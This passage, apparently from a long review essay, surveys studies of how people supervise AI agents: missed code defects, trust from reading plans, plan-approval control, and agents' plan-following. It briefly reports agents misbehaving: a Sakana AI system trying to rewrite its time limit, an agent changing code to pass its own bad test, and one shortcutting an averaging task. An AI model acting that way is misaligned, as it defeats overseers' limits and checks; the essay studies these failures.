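| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged classes that were back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
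| Report the status of gym machines | Used the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Used the first request listed instead of the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate class tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Across tasks, the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75%, while average confidence varied by about two-thirds of a point. Participants were about as confident about the class times, which only one of them got right, as about the waiting list, which nearly half of them fixed. Confidence was slightly higher when participants fixed the defect than when they didn't (4.30 against 4.12 in the first three tasks, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the last three), but such a small difference would be little help in spotting bad code.

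Participants did more than run the required tests in 65 of the 71 tasks. In 23 of those, the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In another 40, participants tested something specific to the task. In five of those 40 tasks they tested for the wrong problem, and in another five they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't recognize it.

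The code in the billing task was supposed to subtract refunds, but it ignored them. A sensible check can easily miss this, such as a test with a cancelled charge, which the code passes. Only a test that includes a refund exposes the flaw, because the balance should be zero after a charge and an equal refund, and it isn't. Someone who tests the cancelled charge has made an effort and seen a correct result, so they understandably feel more confident than they should. The same could happen to a traveller who checks every price and departure time in an agent's plan but never compares the return date with the last day of the conference.

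After the first three tasks, participants saw how their code had performed. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it, but their average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. As a group, they were right nearly twice as often after the feedback, so the same level of confidence was better justified. The paper treats the result as a failure to become better calibrated, which is fair for the participants who kept missing defects.

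Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions separated successes from failures better than their confidence ratings did. Thoroughness ratings averaged 4.14 when participants fixed a silent defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a full point more thorough on the one they fixed. Participants had some idea of how hard they had looked, but they didn't seem to take it into account when they rated their confidence. Tasks took an average of 10.8 minutes when the defect was fixed and 5.8 minutes when it was missed.

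Kaufman and Murali found a similar pattern with more people and smaller tasks. Their programmers recognized 74% of the correct checks as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 regardless of whether the check was correct or the programmer judged it correctly. The gap was widest for code that returns the items two lists have in common, where 92% of programmers recognized the correct check but only 10% spotted the incorrect one, whose error shows only when a shared item appears twice in the first list. Programmers took an average of 123 seconds to reject an incorrect check and 97 seconds to accept one by mistake.

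In both studies, people who missed a flaw were usually confident. But the researchers measured confidence only once per task, after the participant had decided, so we can't tell whether it had grown. It may have been high from the moment the code appeared.

### Advice with steps missing

Two experiments measured confidence before and after people worked with flawed AI output. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) had people plan four events, including a camping trip and a dinner party, with advice from GPT-4. The researchers had secretly removed an important step from each piece of advice. Before and after writing each plan, participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were in themselves and in the AI's information.

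In the first experiment, 200 people could choose whether to see the AI's advice, and they chose to see it for 81% of the events. Those who asked for it became more confident in the AI, while those who declined it became more confident in themselves. But people who already trusted the AI more were also more likely to ask for its advice, and people who trusted themselves more were less likely to, so a selection effect could explain some of the difference.

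For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 300 new people and randomly chose 146 of them to see advice for the second and third events. This time they removed three steps from each piece of advice. The other 154 planned everything alone.

Seeing the advice made people slightly more confident in the AI. Among participants who started with average confidence in it, those who saw the advice ended up 0.24 standard deviations higher than those who didn't. The effect was larger for people who started with less confidence. The published estimates imply a gain of about 0.38 standard deviations for people who started one standard deviation below the average, compared with about 0.10 for people who started one standard deviation above it.

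The effect on people's confidence in themselves is less clear. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that seeing the advice raised it, but their figures don't show a general increase. The advice made no difference among people who started with average self-confidence. Those who started low ended slightly higher than similar people who saw no advice, and those who started high ended slightly lower, by about 0.11 standard deviations in each case. The advice seems to have moved people toward the middle, perhaps because it reassured nervous planners and showed confident ones ideas they hadn't thought of.

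People became more confident in an AI whose advice was missing three important steps, and most of them didn't supply what was missing. Participants who saw the advice included 18% of the removed steps in their plans, compared with 25% for people who planned alone. The gap is small, but it does not support the hope that people will read AI advice critically. Participants missed these steps even though the experimenters offered a $10 bonus for the most complete plan for each event.

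The extra confidence may still have been reasonable. Plans written with the advice covered 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44% for plans written without it. The advice was useful, and someone who had never thought of asking an AI to plan a dinner party had good reason to think better of AI afterward. All the advice had steps missing, so the experiment can't show whether complete advice would have raised confidence more.

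The gain also didn't seem to last. Everyone planned the fourth event without advice. Before planning it, people who had seen advice for the previous two events were not significantly more confident in the AI than people who hadn't.

This experiment has the random assignment and repeated ratings that a test of plan approval needs, but its participants did not have to approve anything. They wrote their own plans, drawing on the advice. They gave their first rating before seeing any advice, so the change between the two ratings includes any effect of reading the advice, judging it and copying from it. A quarter of the plans written with advice were more than 80% similar to it.

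### Rising, failing to fall, or high already

Confidence rose over time in only one of these cases. Colombatto and colleagues randomly gave people incomplete advice, and those people became more confident in the AI. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also found higher confidence when people missed errors. The new interface probably caused it, but it is a difference between two displays, not a rise over time. The same is true of the incomplete comments that Kaufman and Murali tested.

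In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants saw the results of their first three tasks but were about as sure of themselves in the next three. Confidence that fails to fall is a different problem from confidence that grows, and a researcher would look for it after people learn of their mistakes instead of after they approve a plan.

Of the three patterns, the best supported is confidence that was already high when researchers first asked about it. It appears in the study of 36 people who supervised a coding agent and in Kaufman and Murali's study of 86 programmers. In both studies, people who missed a flaw were nearly as sure as people who found one.

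The claim that approving a flawed plan makes people more confident in it is untested, and related evidence supports it only weakly. It may also be hard to test with the usual questionnaires. If most people who miss a flaw already rate their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, the scale leaves little room for an increase, so a researcher could miss one. Asking for a percentage would help, since someone could go from 80% to 90% sure and give the same answer on a five-point scale both times.

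## Does a plan win trust simply by being shown?

People who overlook a flaw may already be confident before they approve a plan, because an orderly, detailed plan is persuasive. If so, approving or editing the plan adds little trust. A traveller shown the six steps to Amsterdam and back would trust the plan about equally whether they accepted it, reworded a step or only read it. The experiment by He and colleagues fits this explanation. People who could only read the plans trusted flawed ones about as often as sound ones, and people who could edit them did little better. But everyone in that experiment saw a plan, so we can't tell how much they would have trusted the agent without one.

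### Picturing the plan at work

*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviews experiments in which people became more confident that something was true after explaining why it might be or imagining it happening. Koehler argues that people explain or imagine something by temporarily assuming it is true and asking how well it accounts for the evidence. This changes how they frame the problem, how they judge evidence and what else they look for, so other possibilities seem less likely than they should.

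Reading a plan requires a similar assumption. To make sense of step 5, which adds the flights to the calendar, the traveller has to suppose that the agent has already booked them. By the time they reach the email in step 6, they have pictured the whole trip going smoothly, and nothing has prompted them to imagine missing the last day of the conference. According to Koehler, any task that makes people treat an idea as true is enough to raise their confidence in it. If so, reading the plan would raise the traveller's confidence in it even if they were never asked to approve it.

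Unlike the people in Koehler's review, most plan readers don't produce the explanation themselves. But according to Tešić and Hahn, research has consistently found that providing an explanation for something also raises confidence in it. If producing an explanation has a stronger effect than reading one, co-editing a plan could still add to trust, because a user who writes a step has to imagine it more fully than one who skims it.

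### More detail, less chance

Detail can also make a plan seem more likely to work than it is. The chance that two things both happen is never higher than the chance that one of them does, but people often think it is when the two make a good story. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked 245 students in 1982 to estimate the chances of various events in the following year. Half of them estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. An earthquake is only one possible cause of a deadly flood, yet the average estimate was 3.1% for the earthquake and flood, compared with 2.2% for a flood of any kind. People at a forecasting conference, most of them professional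 analysts, made the same mistake. They put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14%, and the chance of such a break together with a Russian invasion of Poland at 0.47%.

Added details make a claim seem more probable when they are connected. Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second can't be more probable, but 58% chose it. When another group was asked about one man having a heart attack and a different man being over 55, only 29% made the mistake. The steps of a plan are similarly connected, since each one gives a reason for the next.

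Critics object that people may take "probable" to mean something closer to "plausible". That may explain some of the answers, but the problem remains for plans, because a user who accepts a plan for being plausible still hasn't judged how likely it is to work.

Suppose that each of the six steps in the travel plan has a 95% chance of being right, provided that the earlier ones were. The chance that all six are right is

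0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

so about one trip in four goes wrong somewhere. A traveller who considers the steps one at a time will find each of them very likely to be right, and may feel about 95% sure of the whole trip. Now suppose the agent expands step 3 to promise a quiet room with breakfast, five minutes' walk from the conference. The plan looks more careful, but it now depends on such a room being free. If the chance of that is 80%, the chance that everything goes as written falls to 0.95⁵ × 0.80, or about 62%.

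Tversky and Kahneman think this is a general problem with judging plans by imagining them. People can easily picture a plan succeeding, because success is a single sequence of likely steps. They tend to underestimate the chance that it will fail, because it can fail in many ways that are each unlikely.

A plan with more mistakes can be more persuasive if the mistakes are consistent with each other. If the agent had reserved the hotel for Tuesday night only, the reservation would have matched the mistaken Wednesday flight, but two bookings would have been wrong instead of one. A traveller who only checked that the steps agreed with each other would trust this version more.

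The comparison with floods and earthquakes has a limit. Describing an earthquake doesn't make one more likely, but an agent that has written "lands before 10 a.m." in its plan is probably more likely to book a flight that does. A detailed plan can therefore lead to a better trip than a vague one, and users may still trust it more than they should.

### Hiring with and without the AI's reasons

The best experimental evidence for persuasion comes from a study of an AI's reasoning rather than its plans. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people acted as hiring managers. They studied ten past hiring decisions, then judged each of 40 candidates twice, first without help and then after seeing a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each correct decision earned them 7.5 cents, for a bonus of up to $6 on top of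 a $4 fee.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups of about 250. The first group saw a message saying the AI was thinking, followed by its recommendation. The second also saw a paragraph of its reasoning, and the third saw three different lines of reasoning for the same recommendation. In one example, the AI argued against hiring a candidate because the company had turned down someone with the same experience and a much better education.

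For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same two scores, one for education and one for experience. For the other 20, participants also had a score for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the other two. The researchers told participants that the AI didn't have this score. The task was designed so that the AI would be more accurate than people with the same information, but less accurate than people with the extra score.

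| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI, same information | Agreed with the AI, extra score | Rise in accuracy with the extra score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| One line of reasoning | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Three lines of reasoning | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

When participants had the extra score, seeing the AI's reasoning made them agree with the AI 4.0 to 4.4 percentage points more often. The effect is small, less than one extra candidate in 20, but very unlikely to be due to chance. Taking part can't explain it, because all three groups made the same decisions and differed only in what they saw. Participants also had to give their own answer first, so they hadn't simply let the AI think for them.

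Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's reasoning made participants rely less on what only they knew. Accuracy rose less among participants who saw reasoning, which supports this conclusion, but that was partly because the reasoning had already made them slightly more accurate with the first 20 candidates, when following the AI was usually a good idea. The change in agreement is stronger evidence. After participants learned that the AI lacked the most important score, agreement with it fell by 11.5 points among those who saw no reasoning, but by only about 9 points among those who did.

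One purpose of showing users a plan is to let them add what the agent doesn't know, such as a traveller's promise to meet a friend in Amsterdam on Wednesday evening. If a well-argued plan makes the traveller less likely to mention the promise, showing the plan partly defeats that purpose.

Chen and colleagues call agreement with the AI trust, but agreement is reliance, and their only questionnaire about trust came before the task. Three lines of reasoning also had about the same effect as one, so their results don't support the idea that more detail is always more persuasive. However, the longer version added arguments for one decision, whereas extra detail in a plan adds events that have to happen.

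### Announcing each step

An agent can also describe its steps without asking for approval. In *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) tested this with 45 car company employees, who sat in a mock-up of a car and gave requests to a voice assistant. One request was to find a contact's address in an email, navigate there and add a charging stop if the battery would run low. One version displayed a message that it was planning and then said nothing until it had nearly finished, which took up to 45 seconds in total. The other announced a planned step or a result every five seconds.

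Each participant used both versions. They trusted the assistant that made announcements about 0.3 points more on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.60). The effect is small and could be close to zero, but it occurred without anyone approving or editing a plan.

The trust may have come from the results the assistant announced, though, rather than from its plan. The assistant announced both planned steps, such as searching for a restaurant, and results, such as having found one with a five-minute detour. Hearing that a search has succeeded is a good reason to trust the assistant, whatever one thinks of its plan. Kirmayr and colleagues didn't test a version that announced only the plan or only the results, so we can't tell which mattered.

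Participants also found the assistant less frustrating when it made announcements and felt that it was much faster, although both versions took the same time. Some of the extra trust may have been relief at not waiting in silence. Because the researchers scripted every reply and every request succeeded, the study can't show whether announcements would still have increased trust when the assistant announced a mistake.

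An older experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of showing a plan. In *Trusting Artificial Agents*, Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023) had 60 people play a cooking video game with an AI partner. Half of them could see the partner's intentions on screen, from its overall goal to its next movement. After 50 rounds, these players trusted the partner significantly more than the others did and thought it had contributed more to the team, but the two groups' game scores did not differ significantly.

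The partner was the same in both groups, so the extra trust didn't come from the partner cooking better. That trust may still have been partly reasonable. Players who could see the partner's intentions pressed fewer keys for a similar score, perhaps because they knew what it would do next and could stay out of its way. They had also played for most of an hour before rating the partner, so their trust was more than a first impression.

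### Information in a plan

Some of the trust people gain from seeing a plan should be justified, because a plan contains real information. A traveller who reads that the agent will search for flights to Amsterdam on Tuesday learns, rather than guesses, that it has understood that part of the request. Plan quality can also predict results. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 runs of programming agents, in which good plans helped the agents fix software problems, while poor plans were worse than no plan. A user who could tell good plans from poor ones would have good reason to trust an agent more after reading a good one.

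Readers do notice some flaws. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read an AI's reasoning about whether the behavior in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The researchers had left some of the reasoning intact and introduced an error into the rest.

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 16% | 3.23 |
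| Missing a step | 39% | 2.86 |
| Contradicted itself | 69% | 2.33 |
| Invented a detail | 66% | 2.22 |

Trust fell by about a point when the reasoning contained a contradiction or made-up information, so people didn't trust text just because it was orderly. It fell much less when a step was missing, as one was from the credit card plan in the experiment by He and colleagues. Park and colleagues asked participants to look for errors before rating their trust, which probably made them more critical than someone glancing at a plan.

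A plan is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the agent wrote it. As *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) puts it, "the explanation and the behaviour share a source". An agent that has misread the return date will state the wrong day as fluently as the right one. The traveller can catch that mistake, but may have no reason to doubt the plan if the agent is wrong about whether a ticket includes luggage. Even a sound plan is informative only if the agent follows it, and some developers assume it does when they judge the agent's code by its plan.

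### Plans shown and hidden

To find out how much of the added trust is justified, a researcher could randomly choose which participants see the agent's plans, some sound and some flawed, without asking anyone to approve them. All participants would read the user's request, learn that the agent had made a plan, and wait equally long. Before the agent acted, they would say whether they trusted it to get the task right.

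People who can't see the agent's plans can't tell which are flawed, so they should trust the agent equally often whether its plan is sound or flawed. Suppose they trust it 60% of the time. If people who see the plans trust 80% of the sound ones and 80% of the flawed ones, seeing the plans has only raised their trust. If they trust 80% of the sound plans and 40% of the flawed ones, seeing the plans has helped them tell the two apart without changing their average level of trust. A result of 85% and 65% would show both effects, with average trust up by 15 points and the gap between sound and flawed plans up from zero to 20 points. Adding a group that also approves the plans would show whether approval has any effect beyond reading.

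Nobody seems to have run this experiment with plans. Schroder and colleagues compared hidden plans with visible ones but didn't measure trust.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes a similar experiment with exam answers. High school graduates judged whether an AI had correctly solved eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of its answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Each of the five groups had about 25 people. One group read arguments both for and against the answer, and the other four are closest to the comparison between hidden and visible plans.

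| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| The AI's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% | 16 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. But in their figures, people who saw the full reasoning accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, so it seems to have informed people more than persuaded them. Each percentage rests on only about 100 judgments, so even a 15-point difference is uncertain.

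The full reasoning may also have persuaded participants to accept wrong answers. When participants said it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but their judgments were right only 56% of the time. However, some of them may have called the reasoning helpful because they had already decided that the answer was correct.

Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems that most participants couldn't solve, so users may learn more from a visible plan if they can check it against what they asked for.

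## How much control does approving a plan give?

If a user approves a plan without changing it, the result is the same as if the agent had never asked. A traveller who approves an agent's six-step plan for a trip to Amsterdam could have stopped the trip, but the agent still planned all of it. How much control approval gives depends on what the user can do besides approve or reject the plan, and on whether the agent follows it.

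### Veto, edit, limit and stop

A user can have up to four kinds of actual control over an agent. A veto lets them keep a plan from running. Editing lets them replace it with a different plan. They can also set limits that apply whatever the plan is, such as a spending cap, and they can stop the agent midway to end the task or correct it. Saying yes to an unchanged plan involves only the veto, which the user has decided not to use. (In Claude Code, the same answer also sets a limit on how freely the agent may edit.)

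Rejecting a plan can prevent any harm it would do, but doesn't give the user a good plan. A traveller who rejects the Amsterdam plan still has no flights, and needs an edited or new plan to get home on Thursday.

Users differ in how much effort they put into setting limits. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about their coding agents. One kept a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete, while another mostly left the default settings alone. Limits also work only if the agent can't change them. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a Sakana AI system that ran scientific experiments by itself. When its experiments exceeded the time limit, it tried to rewrite the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

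A user has to notice that something is wrong to stop an agent midway, but the developers in the interviews rarely watched their agents work. One of them found that giving new directions to an agent that had gone off course didn't correct it, so they had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) builds on Thomas Sheridan's account of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots. Sheridan's supervisor plans, instructs, monitors, intervenes and learns for next time, and often has to go back and give new instructions. Approving a plan comes early in this loop. The researchers studied public discussions on Reddit and found that developers coped with the work of supervision partly by concentrating on planning. That effort helps only if the agent then follows the plan.

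The experiment by He and colleagues shows that control over a plan and control over its execution can't replace each other. In two of the six tasks, the agent almost always failed without user involvement. In the currency task, the plan wrongly put two transactions in one step. In the Japan trip task, the plan was sound, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

| Task | Correct results, agent alone | User supervised actions | User could edit the plan | Both |
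|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Trip to Japan (sound plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

People supervising the currency task could correct each of the agent's actions but couldn't add new ones, so none of them got it to sell the dollars. Being able to edit the Japan plan didn't help because the problem wasn't in the plan. Even when people had the kind of control that could fix the problem, most didn't use it.

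### When a sound plan ends badly

Across the whole experiment, 235 of the 717 tasks with a top-rated plan (33%) still ended with the wrong result. He et al. sorted these failures by cause. In 48.9%, the agent chose the right actions but got at least one detail wrong. In 48.5%, it failed to produce a valid action at some step, and in the remaining 2.6% it chose the wrong action.

The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, and a current model would produce far fewer invalid actions. Most of the failures also came from one task, a trip to Japan. The published success rates imply that participants who couldn't edit had about 125 failures with sound plans, about 108 of them on that task. On the alarm and flight tasks, a sound plan failed only about 7% of the time.

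The trip to Japan went wrong because its plan had a step for choosing an itinerary, and approving that step left the choice to the agent. Newer agents can still repeat this problem. Likewise, "a hotel near the conference" could describe dozens of hotels, good and bad. A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the example of a program that plans a route from X to Y with a stop at T. A good programmer would realize that the program has to ask how long the stop will be, but an agent following the plan literally would just add T to the route.

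An agent can also fill in the wrong details even when a step is specific. A traveller may approve "book an evening flight on Thursday" and get a seat for Thursday of the following week. On long projects, agents can lose track of details they settled earlier. Another developer saw an agent make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one.

Surprises are harder to handle because the agent may no longer be able to follow the plan. If the early flights on Tuesday are sold out, it could book a later one, try another airport or ask the traveller. Magentic-UI asks for approval again when it replans. An agent that doesn't do this will follow a plan the user never approved, though the new plan may well be better.

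### How often agents keep to a plan

Even an agent that nearly always follows a step will often depart from a plan somewhere. If it follows each of six steps with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it follows the whole plan only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶), even when every step is correct. In practice, departures are unlikely to be independent, because an agent that has lost track of the plan at step 3 will probably depart from step 4 too. If departures cluster, the agent will follow more plans in full, and the figure could be anywhere between 74% and 95%.

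Agents did much worse in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026). Three open-weight models wrote plans and then carried them out, with nothing to force them to follow the steps. A program checked whether the agent had completed every step in order, ignoring any extra actions in between. Between 4% and 64% of the six- and seven-step plans passed this check, depending on the model and the kind of task. The agents did best on one of the two sets of web-browsing tasks and worst on fixing software.

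This test is strict because skipping one minor step counts as a failure. It is also partly subjective. The program agreed only weakly with two human judges (kappas of 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the judges agreed with each other hardly any better (0.35). Two people who approve the same plan could easily disagree about whether the agent followed it.

A plan constrains an agent more when ordinary software chooses the next step and the model only carries it out. On simulated household tasks, the model DeepSeek-V4 succeeded 48% of the time when it had a plan only as guidance, 56% when software made it follow a fixed plan, and 84% when software divided the task into smaller goals and assigned them to separate workers. An AI judge rated the three kinds of plan about equally, and its ratings of individual plans barely predicted success. A user who read only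 the plans would therefore have had little basis for choosing between the versions of the agent.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied plan-following on a larger scale, in 21,120 attempts by a programming agent to fix real software problems. The agent ran on one of four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 or Devstral-small. Its standard four-phase plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, write a fix, and test the fix.

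Liu and colleagues score each attempt on three fractions:

- Coverage is the share of the planned phases that the agent carries out at all.
- Order is the share of the planned phases that it first reaches in the right order.
- Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of planned and unplanned phases together, so it falls when the agent adds other kinds of work.

The overall score is the cube root of the three multiplied together. An agent that finds the code, writes a fix and stops has done two of the four phases, in the right order, and nothing else. Its score is

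(0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

The models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small usually went through all four phases in order but added work, such as running the project's existing tests. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the problem was easy. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing to the plan but skipped parts of it. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least.

All four models fixed fewer problems without the plan, and repeating it every five steps raised every model's success rate. This fits the researchers' suspicion that a plan loses influence as the agent's working text fills up with files and error messages. On a harder set of problems, plan-following scores were 13% lower on average.

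Successful attempts followed the plan significantly more closely than failed ones with Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but not with the other two models. The agent solved some problems only when it had no plan. In the cases the researchers inspected, the plan required a test to reproduce the bug, but the agent wrote a bad test and then kept changing its code to pass it.

These scores don't directly measure a user's control. The agent's developers wrote the standard plan, and nobody approved it before each attempt. The scores also record only which kinds of work the agent did, so an agent that goes through every phase but changes the wrong file can still get a perfect score. A user who has approved a change to a specific file would want a stricter measure.

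*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts user reports of agents' failures. In 763 reports (11.5%), the agent departed from the expected course, such as a plan it had shared with the user. Only 117 (1.8%) were about the plan itself. These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents depart from plans. The reports may also undercount flawed plans, because a user who approved one may not realize it caused the failure.

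### Judging the work by its plan

Some developers rely on the plan even after the agent has finished. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite five of their 17 developers as treating the plan as a faithful account of what the agent did and judging the output by how good the plan seemed. One looked at the plan and objected to anything they didn't like, but said of the agent's work, "I don't care what it does in between." Another had started writing detailed specifications for the agent to follow, because checking every step took too long.

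Other participants were more careful, including one who read every line of code the agent wrote. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same large company as the researchers. The interviews show that some developers use this shortcut, but not how common it is.

Relying on the plan instead of reading all the code is reasonable when the steps are small and specific, and when a departure from the plan would be obvious or easy to undo. The developers usually gave their agents small tasks, and agents most often follow a plan when it is short. If a step is to rename a button, the developer will soon see whether the agent did it, so reading the code would waste time.

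Approving a plan fails as a control when the agent can skip a step and still produce a result that looks right. Passi and Singh describe a biology laboratory's test in which an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the accepted range and passed the test. A less typical fly would have given a wrong result. The researchers discovered the mistake only when they looked at how the agent had reached its answer.

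A plan is still useful as a checklist after the agent has finished. A traveller who compares each step with the confirmation emails will notice if the agent booked the hotel for the wrong nights, an error that rereading the plan alone won't reveal.

### Who is to blame?

Approving a plan can make the user responsible for what follows. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users, "you're always in control", because the agent asks permission before consequential actions and users can interrupt it at any time. Passi and Singh object that users in this position often have a button to press but no practical way of knowing when to press it. They call these users "moral crumple zones", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly protect a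 technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for an accident, even if the operator had little control over the technology.

Ben Green argues that people mostly can't catch an algorithm's mistakes, although policies that require them to oversee government algorithms assume they can. Requiring oversight then makes a faulty system seem safe to use and helps the organizations that built and bought it avoid responsibility. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), which cites Green, similarly argues that companies tell users of AI agents to review claims and double-check for mistakes but give them almost none of the tools they would need to do it well.

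One reply is that a veto gives users real influence, whether or not they use it well. The traveller could have read "Wednesday" in step 4 and rejected the plan. If they didn't read it, they had control but neglected to use it. Judging by the rejection rate for Claude Code's plans, many users do use their veto.

This reply is convincing when the user could have seen and understood the flaw. It is weaker for the currency plan, because only someone who remembered how that agent handled its steps could have seen the flaw. It fails for the trip to Japan, where the plan was sound and vetoing it would have been a mistake. Someone who also supervised the agent's actions had a second chance to catch the wrong itinerary, so they bear more responsibility than someone who could only approve the plan.

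The traveller should have noticed the wrong day, but the company that sold them the agent is still responsible for how often it makes such mistakes. Passi and Singh want developers and the organizations that use agents to share the work of oversight, and they recommend access to records after an incident. Those records matter for assigning blame because a click on "Accept" proves only that the user could have rejected the plan. To find out whether the user could have prevented the failure, an investigator also needs the plan the user saw and a log of what the agent did.

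## Why do users feel in control of plans they barely change?

People often say that a plan mode makes them feel in control, yet a user who accepts a plan unchanged hasn't used their power to reject it. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 24 regular spreadsheet users each did two tasks with an agent in Microsoft Excel. They did one task in Act Mode, where the agent started work immediately, and the other in Plan Mode, where the agent could ask questions, wrote a plan of up to seven short steps, and waited. Users could rewrite, add, delete or reorder the steps, run only the first few, or ask for changes in the chat. Some participants made a budget and a personal schedule, while the others searched large tables for a vacation and a movie.

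Only two of the 24 participants edited the steps directly, and ten changed the first plan in any way, including through requests in the chat. Six ran the plan in parts. But 14 said they liked being able to edit or rearrange the steps because it would help them control or steer the agent. One compared the plan to a game plan that they could add to if something was missing.

The finished spreadsheets had similar contents in both modes, and participants felt much the same about them.

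| Statement participants chose | Plan Mode | Act Mode |
|---|---|---|
| I am creatively responsible for this spreadsheet | 16 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| I'm very satisfied with the spreadsheet | 22 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| The spreadsheet was what I was aiming for | 19 of 24 | 20 of 24 |

Plan Mode did better when participants compared the two modes directly. They tended to choose Plan Mode as the one they could steer toward their own goals, and Act Mode as the one that steered them toward its goals. The preference was strong for budgets and schedules but mixed for vacations and movies.

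A direct comparison can turn a slight preference into a clear result. The researchers demonstrated Plan Mode's editing features in a tutorial, which may have taught participants to think of it as the mode with the controls. They didn't ask participants how much control they felt they had, so the evidence for that comes mostly from what participants said aloud.

Participants did shape the spreadsheets, mainly by answering the agent's questions. They answered 88 of the 99 questions it asked in Plan Mode, and those answers supplied 4.1 of the roughly nine requirements the average participant gave. Only 0.7 came from reacting to the plan. However, Plan Mode mostly affected the timing of requirements, since participants gave about as many new ones in Act Mode (6.4, compared with 6.5), often after seeing a first version of the spreadsheet.

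Being asked questions may be enough to make people feel in control. Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, had eight people try a tool that asks questions and displays its assumptions before it makes an image, story or video. The questions were the only feature that all eight rated as giving them more agency than their usual AI tools. But one participant, after choosing from the tool's options at every step, no longer knew whether the result was what they had originally wanted. The study was tiny and had no comparison group, so this evidence is weak.

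### More control, similar results

People who do edit can also feel more in control without getting better results. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 18 experienced Python users each did six data analysis tasks with three versions of an AI assistant. The conversational version attempted the whole task and took corrections only through chat. The phasewise version let users edit the AI's assumptions, then its plan, then its code. The stepwise version worked one step at a time and let users edit its assumptions and code at each step.

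The researchers made sure that the AI couldn't do the tasks alone. In ten trial runs of each task on each version, it failed every time. When asked for the best-rated products by Nivea, for example, it overlooked the company's sub-brands. Participants had to tell the experimenter when they thought the result was correct. If it wasn't, the experimenter gave them a hint about the remaining problem.

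| Version | Tasks unfinished, out of 36 | Hints needed |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational | 1 | 13 |
| Phasewise | 2 | 10 |
| Stepwise | 4 | 8 |

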